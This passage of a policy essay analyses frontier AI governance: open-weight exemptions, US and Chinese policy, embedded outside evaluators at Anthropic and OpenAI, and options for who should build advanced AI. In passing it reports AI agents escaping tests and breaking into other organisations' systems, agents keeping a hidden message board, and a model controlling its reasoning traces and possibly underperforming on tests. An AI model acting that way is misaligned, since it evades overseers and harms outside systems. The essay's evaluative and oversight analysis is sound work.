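If the aim is to catch dangerous models before release, this exemption covers the wrong models, because nobody can recall open weights once they are published. For now the exemption probably makes little difference, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the framework doesn't cover them either way. It would matter if an American company published weights close to the frontier. Xinhua adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped, but by then the weights could already be public.

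US officials have been less welcoming to Chinese open-weight models than to open-weight models in general. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. But that month officials were also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Two Republican committee chairs wanted to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

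A disclosure rule would tell customers which model an agent uses, which is useful to them regardless of their views on China. But it would single out models by country of origin, and customers might equally want to know if an agent depends on an American company that can retire its model. Neither measure would keep the weights from criminals. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

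On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor could ask to see raw reasoning traces but couldn't go to court if the company refused.

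### China

The Chinese government promotes open-source AI and regulates the services that companies build with it. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for supporting open-source communities. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China is responsible for what the chatbot generates, and needs a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. These rules cover services, so a company that only publishes weights seems to fall largely outside them. Z.ai presented its two-week delay as its own decision.

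The American committee chairs allege that Beijing uses government support, low prices and wide distribution to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to give weights away, such as winning customers who would otherwise choose a better-known American product, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish the two motives.

The content rules could make Chinese models' reasoning less informative. A company that shows users a model's reasoning trace is presumably responsible for what the trace says, so it has a reason to train the model to keep forbidden subjects out. Researchers could test for this effect in DeepSeek's or Moonshot's open-weight models by repeating the hint experiments with politically sensitive questions and comparing the results with those for neutral ones.

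## Who should build systems close to the frontier

Laws set requirements for developers but mostly don't specify who should build the most capable systems. People have proposed at least five answers: a few closed companies under outside inspection, companies that publish their weights, research institutes that publish everything, a public laboratory run by one or more governments, and nobody beyond a certain capability until some conditions are met.

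Five questions are useful for comparing them:

- **Security.** Can the builder keep thieves from taking the weights, and keep its own agents from getting out?
- **Outside checks.** Can people the builder doesn't control find out what it is doing and tell the public?
- **Incentives.** What does the builder gain by hurrying?
- **Breadth of benefit.** Who can use the system, and on whose terms?
- **Reversibility.** Can the builder undo a mistake?

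Publishing a model's weights spreads the benefit, but the release can't be undone. That matters little for an agent that books flights and a great deal for one that could help someone start a pandemic, so the best builder may depend on what the system can do.

### Closed companies under inspection

The most modest proposal leaves the leading companies in place and lets outsiders watch them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for doing more than before. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that he feared a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

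Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains and uses its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic committed to evaluators immediately and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

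The usual alternative is to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, whose business is evaluating models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model.

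In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the industry should not police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei has since moved some way toward this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Authorities could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

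Until such a law exists, the companies set the terms for outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to better terms with METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

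OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations. The agreements differ a good deal:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six staff for four months; restricted contact with employees |
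| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitors | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inside of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

A standard on recurrent depth would have to limit how much computation models do between written tokens, and METR can't check that for Anthropic's models if it can't see their architecture. At OpenAI, no assessor can read the staff's Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those messages might explain why OpenAI restarted its agents in July after finding their message board. The agents' transcripts can't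 explain that decision.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential.

Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper that argued for monitoring traces, was one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired before the announcement. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right that the four organisations are good choices and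 that the programme still falls short of what Altman promised.

Evaluators' funding is another difficulty. METR takes donations but no fees, although the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic pays its first named evaluator, Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie.

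### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has already carried out one inspection that shows what this arrangement can produce. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This work was separate from the embedded programme and began before it.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Much of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models. Employees who used the most capable of these reported being about 12 times as productive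 as without AI. That figure deserves little weight, since it comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey.

METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

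Outsiders could not have reached these findings from released models, and the findings were awkward for a company about to go public. But readers can't check most of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

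His second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for acceleration would spread it. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence and say whether it agreed, without the public seeing any of it. If a regulator chose that evaluator, Anthropic's preferences would also matter less.

Closed companies do best on reversibility, since they can withdraw a model. They do poorly on incentives, and their security is unproven at best. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped tests and got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, which suggests it thought its existing protection was inadequate.

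### Companies that publish weights

Advocates of open weights, such as the signatories of the July 2026 letter, want companies to compete to build models that anyone can download. This approach does best on how widely it spreads the benefits and worst on how easily it can be reversed. It is clearly feasible, since Z.ai and Moonshot have come within months of the frontier.

Outsiders can check open-weight companies less thoroughly than the companies' supporters tend to assume. Anyone can test the finished model, but the weights don't show what its agents did during training or what the company uses internally. An open-weight developer could have had the accident OpenAI had in July, and would need embedded evaluators for the same reasons.

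Publishing weights doesn't remove the incentive to hurry either. A company that earns money from hosting or support still wants developers to adopt its model before a rival's. Z.ai's two weeks of testing were unusual enough that journalists remarked on them.

### Institutes that publish everything

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights, training code and data of its OLMo models, as well as intermediate versions saved during training. Anyone can therefore search the training data for the source of an odd answer, which is impossible with most open-weight models. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the data that match a model's output word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, but it gives researchers a place to start.

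Apertus, released in September 2025 by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, takes a similar approach. Its developers excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI training, and included more than a thousand languages. Covering so many languages extends the benefits of AI to people whom low prices alone would not reach, since few companies would make money from a model that handles Romansh well.

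Neither project is near the frontier. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for Heron, that took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the European threshold that GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023. The largest OLMo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 compared its reasoning version with Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, which had come out about seven months earlier and was itself far from the best model available.

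Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked at Ai2, started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025 to close some of this gap. He argued that American researchers were coming to depend on Chinese open models, and called for an American laboratory with at least 10,000 leading chips to build open ones. That would be a large increase for a research institute, but less than 1% of the number of chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

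Institutes have no shareholders and hide very little, so they do well on incentives and outside checks. Their openness is fairly safe for now because they are far behind the frontier. If ATOM succeeded and an institute came within a few months of the frontier, its weights would be as hard to recall as anyone else's, and its published training methods would be the kind of road map McCandlish worries about. It would then have to choose between publishing everything and staying close to the frontier safely.

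### A CERN for AI

More than 20 countries jointly fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because none wanted to pay for its accelerators alone. Under proposals for a "CERN for AI", countries would share the cost of computing power in the same way. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a laboratory, open to European countries and like-minded partners, that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It puts the cost at roughly €30 to €35 billion over the first three years.

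A public laboratory could accept slower progress because it doesn't need to impress investors. Its members could also inspect one another's work, which is a better check than a company choosing its own inspectors. The Centre's plan puts the most sensitive work in the most restricted of several security layers. The comparison with CERN is weakest here, because CERN publishes its results for everyone, while a laboratory near the AI frontier would have to keep some results secret, possibly even from scientists in its own member states.

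Governments also have bad incentives. A state worried about its rivals may hurry as much as a company. A single government with exclusive control of a very capable system is also one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe in their work on coups. Joint control by several governments is safer in this respect, but slower. For example, CERN's founding members signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started in 1957. If AI progress has doubled in speed, a laboratory that takes four years to open could be very far behind by then.

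The resources of the candidates differ enormously:

| Candidate | Money or computing power | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Each used the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.7 million H100 chips in December 2025 | They set the frontier |
| Chinese open-weight companies | All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power | About 4 to 7 months on hacking, in mid-2026 |
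| Ai2 (OLMo) | $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, announced in August 2025 | Well over a year |
| Apertus | A national supercomputer with about 10,750 chips of the H100 generation, shared with other sciences | Well over a year |
| ATOM Project | Seeks at least 10,000 leading chips | Its proposed laboratory is not running |
| CERN for AI | Seeks €30 to €35 billion over three years | Nobody has built it |

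OpenAI used about 160 times as many chips as the whole Swiss machine contains. The Chinese companies show that a developer can follow closely with much less than OpenAI has, partly because it can learn from existing models, but they still have far more than Ai2. Among the candidates without shareholders, only a public laboratory on the scale of the Brussels proposal would have much chance of getting near the frontier, and it would probably need several years.

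### Nobody, until conditions are met

Some people think none of these builders should develop superintelligence yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

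"Pacing" can mean something much weaker. Amodei's September essay links the term to *Pacing the Frontier*, a text from July 2026, but in his version companies would take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it. He says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. His November proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

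A company that delays every new model by three months could lose most of its lead if its closest rivals are four months behind and don't wait. This helps explain why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one it wants the law to require. Fourteen days may be long enough to run some tests, but hardly long enough for a full investigation.

Any limit needs a way to tell when a developer has reached it. A limit on capability relies on tests, which a model like Astra might deliberately underperform on. Compute is easier to count, but METR found that Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in its training compute, so a cap on compute alone might miss much of what matters. A workable rule would probably need both kinds of limit, plus evaluators embedded in the companies to see what they do with their unreleased models. People who want a halt therefore have as much reason as Amodei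 to care about embedded evaluators.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that they don't join. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. This is a fair question, because the answer would show whether the disagreement is about verification and diplomacy or about how dangerous the technology is.

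Governments can lift a ban if waiting proves to be a mistake, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Waiting also means fewer people benefit, because sick people who might have had a new treatment will get it later or not at all. The case for a limit is therefore strongest for capabilities where one failure could do irreversible harm. It is hard to see what the world would gain by delaying an agent that repairs software about as well as those already on sale.

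### The case for a careful builder

A group that fears advanced AI might still decide to build it. Anthropic is the best-known example, and Amodei's two essays contain most of its case:

1. Other organisations will build very capable systems whether or not this group does.
2. The group would be more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place.
3. Being near the frontier makes possible safety research, or influence over other developers, that the group couldn't have from further back.
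4. These gains outweigh the harm the group does by speeding up the field.
5. The group should therefore build.

**Others will build anyway.** This is true of the next few models, since at least five large companies are trying, but it is less clear that they would build as quickly without Anthropic. Anthropic says that rivals distil Claude on an industrial scale, and McCandlish says that details of its methods could help others go faster. Both statements imply that Anthropic's work speeds up its competitors. The premise also tends to make itself true, because each careful new company becomes another competitor. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

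The premise that rivals will advance whatever the group does would no longer hold under an enforceable international limit. It would also be much weaker if rivals' progress turned out to depend on the group's own, for instance if rivals consistently improved soon after the group released a model or published a method.

Anthropic can argue that it would be more careful than other developers, citing the wider access it gives METR, its delayed training run, and the fullest public safety record in the 2025 AI Agent Index. But its agents also broke into other organisations' systems. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the August report then understated how fast the company was moving.

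Lists like these are a poor way to compare companies, because we know about most of Anthropic's faults only through the access it gave METR. A company that lets no outside evaluators in would have a cleaner record. A fair comparison would have the same evaluators examine several companies with the same access. METR began this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it now works inside two of those companies. The premise would fail if METR found no real difference in how the companies handle the same problems, or if the group kept loosening its own limits as it approached them.

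**Working at the frontier makes research and influence possible.** Some safety research needs the newest models. For example, nobody could have discovered Astra's control over its reasoning traces by studying last year's models. But AISI and Apollo tested Astra without building anything comparable, because OpenAI gave them access. So research is a reason to seek access to frontier models, and a reason to build them only if access is unavailable or too limited for the work.

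The case for influence is better. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. He says companies become much more interested in a practice when people who turned them down cite it as what attracted them to Anthropic. The September pledge is a good test of this. Altman matched it almost at once, which an outside critic could hardly have achieved, but OpenAI then delivered something narrower. Competitors may copy the announcement more readily than the practice. It would be good evidence for Amodei's view if, a year from now, OpenAI's assessors had the access Altman promised, and evidence against it if the programme had lapsed after its pilots.

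**Leading the field is worth the acceleration.** Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over safety but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is then racing on both safety and capabilities, which is a bad trade if the safety standard it encourages others to meet is still much too low.

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and a group building near the frontier causes dangerous systems to arrive in 33 months instead of 36. Those 1,000 people each lose three months, or 3,000 months of work in total. If the group pays 100 additional safety researchers for 33 months, it adds 3,300 months of work, a net gain of 300. But if half of those researchers would have worked on safety elsewhere, the group adds only 1,650 months, a net loss of 1,350.

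The example treats every month as equally valuable, which may not be true. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because those models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas researchers can learn a lot from current models. If he is right, losing time now is especially harmful, and so is acceleration by a group whose progress has recently doubled in speed.

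Nobody knows the real numbers, so this premise is the hardest one to test. That also makes it the easiest one to believe for people whose jobs depend on it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Anthropic could make the promise more credible by listing in advance what observations would make it stop and letting METR judge whether they had occurred.

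A group that stays a few months behind the frontier gives the leaders little to copy, so it accelerates them less than a group at the frontier would, though it still adds to the competition behind them. It also has less influence and can't study problems that appear only in the newest models. Its best contribution may be to publish what closed companies keep private.

### A non-profit four months behind

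Suppose a non-profit called Alder has built an agent that repairs software and is four months behind the best closed agents. The best open-weight model is six months behind them. Alder would like to publish everything, but it can decide separately whether to publish the harness, the traces, the weights and the training data.

Alder should publish the harness now, because harnesses are easy to write and withholding the code would protect almost nobody. Before release, it should switch the sandbox on by default, make sure the program people install matches the published source, and pay someone to review the permission rules. If Alder also hosts the agent, it can share the exact instructions for its misuse monitor only with outside evaluators, since attackers could use them to practise evading the monitor.

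Developers should wait before publishing weights, and decide whether to publish based on the type of harm the weights could enable. Publishing today would bring forward open access to this level of ability by about two months, if nobody else gets there first. If the whole field has sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic has, two months now bring nearly as much progress as four months did before October 2025.

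Alder should train a copy of its model not to refuse requests, give it good tools and ask outsiders to attack software with it. If the copy finds serious flaws that the best open model misses, Alder could offer the model to verified defenders through its own servers for those two months, and publish the weights once the most important repairs have reached users. Alder should also ask other developers what they plan, since small marginal risks add up.

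Biology needs a different rule. If the altered agent substantially helped a trained person trying to make a dangerous virus, Alder should not publish the weights, even if it expected a rival to publish its own next month. The rival might change its mind, and nobody could take back Alder's weights once they were published. Alder should write both rules down before it sees the test results, when it has less reason to argue with them.

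Alder should show users the raw reasoning from their own runs, after a light filter removes things like instructions for weapons, but it should delay the bulk release of traces. Alder's monitor should read the unfiltered version, and Alder should promise not to reward or penalise the traces' content. It can also publish a few thousand traces from invented tasks, with their action logs, so that others can test monitors on them.

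Releasing millions of traces is different because it would let another developer train a similar agent, so the decision depends on whether the weights are public. Once they are, Alder gains nothing by withholding its own test traces. If Alder keeps the weights private because the agent has a dangerous skill in biology, it should also withhold traces that show that skill.

Alder should publish most of its training data, in stages. It can release its training code, a full description of the data and the parts it has the right to share. Researchers could then look for the source of odd behaviour, and few others could afford to train a model of this size from scratch. Alder should leave out private records, licensed text it can't pass on, and any documents about pathogens that it filtered out before training. It can describe the filter without listing the documents it removed.

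Alder probably trained its agent on recorded runs of other agents. These recordings look like ordinary training data but work more like traces. They should not be released before the decision on the weights, because a developer with a decent open model could train on them to reproduce much of the agent's skill without downloading the agent.
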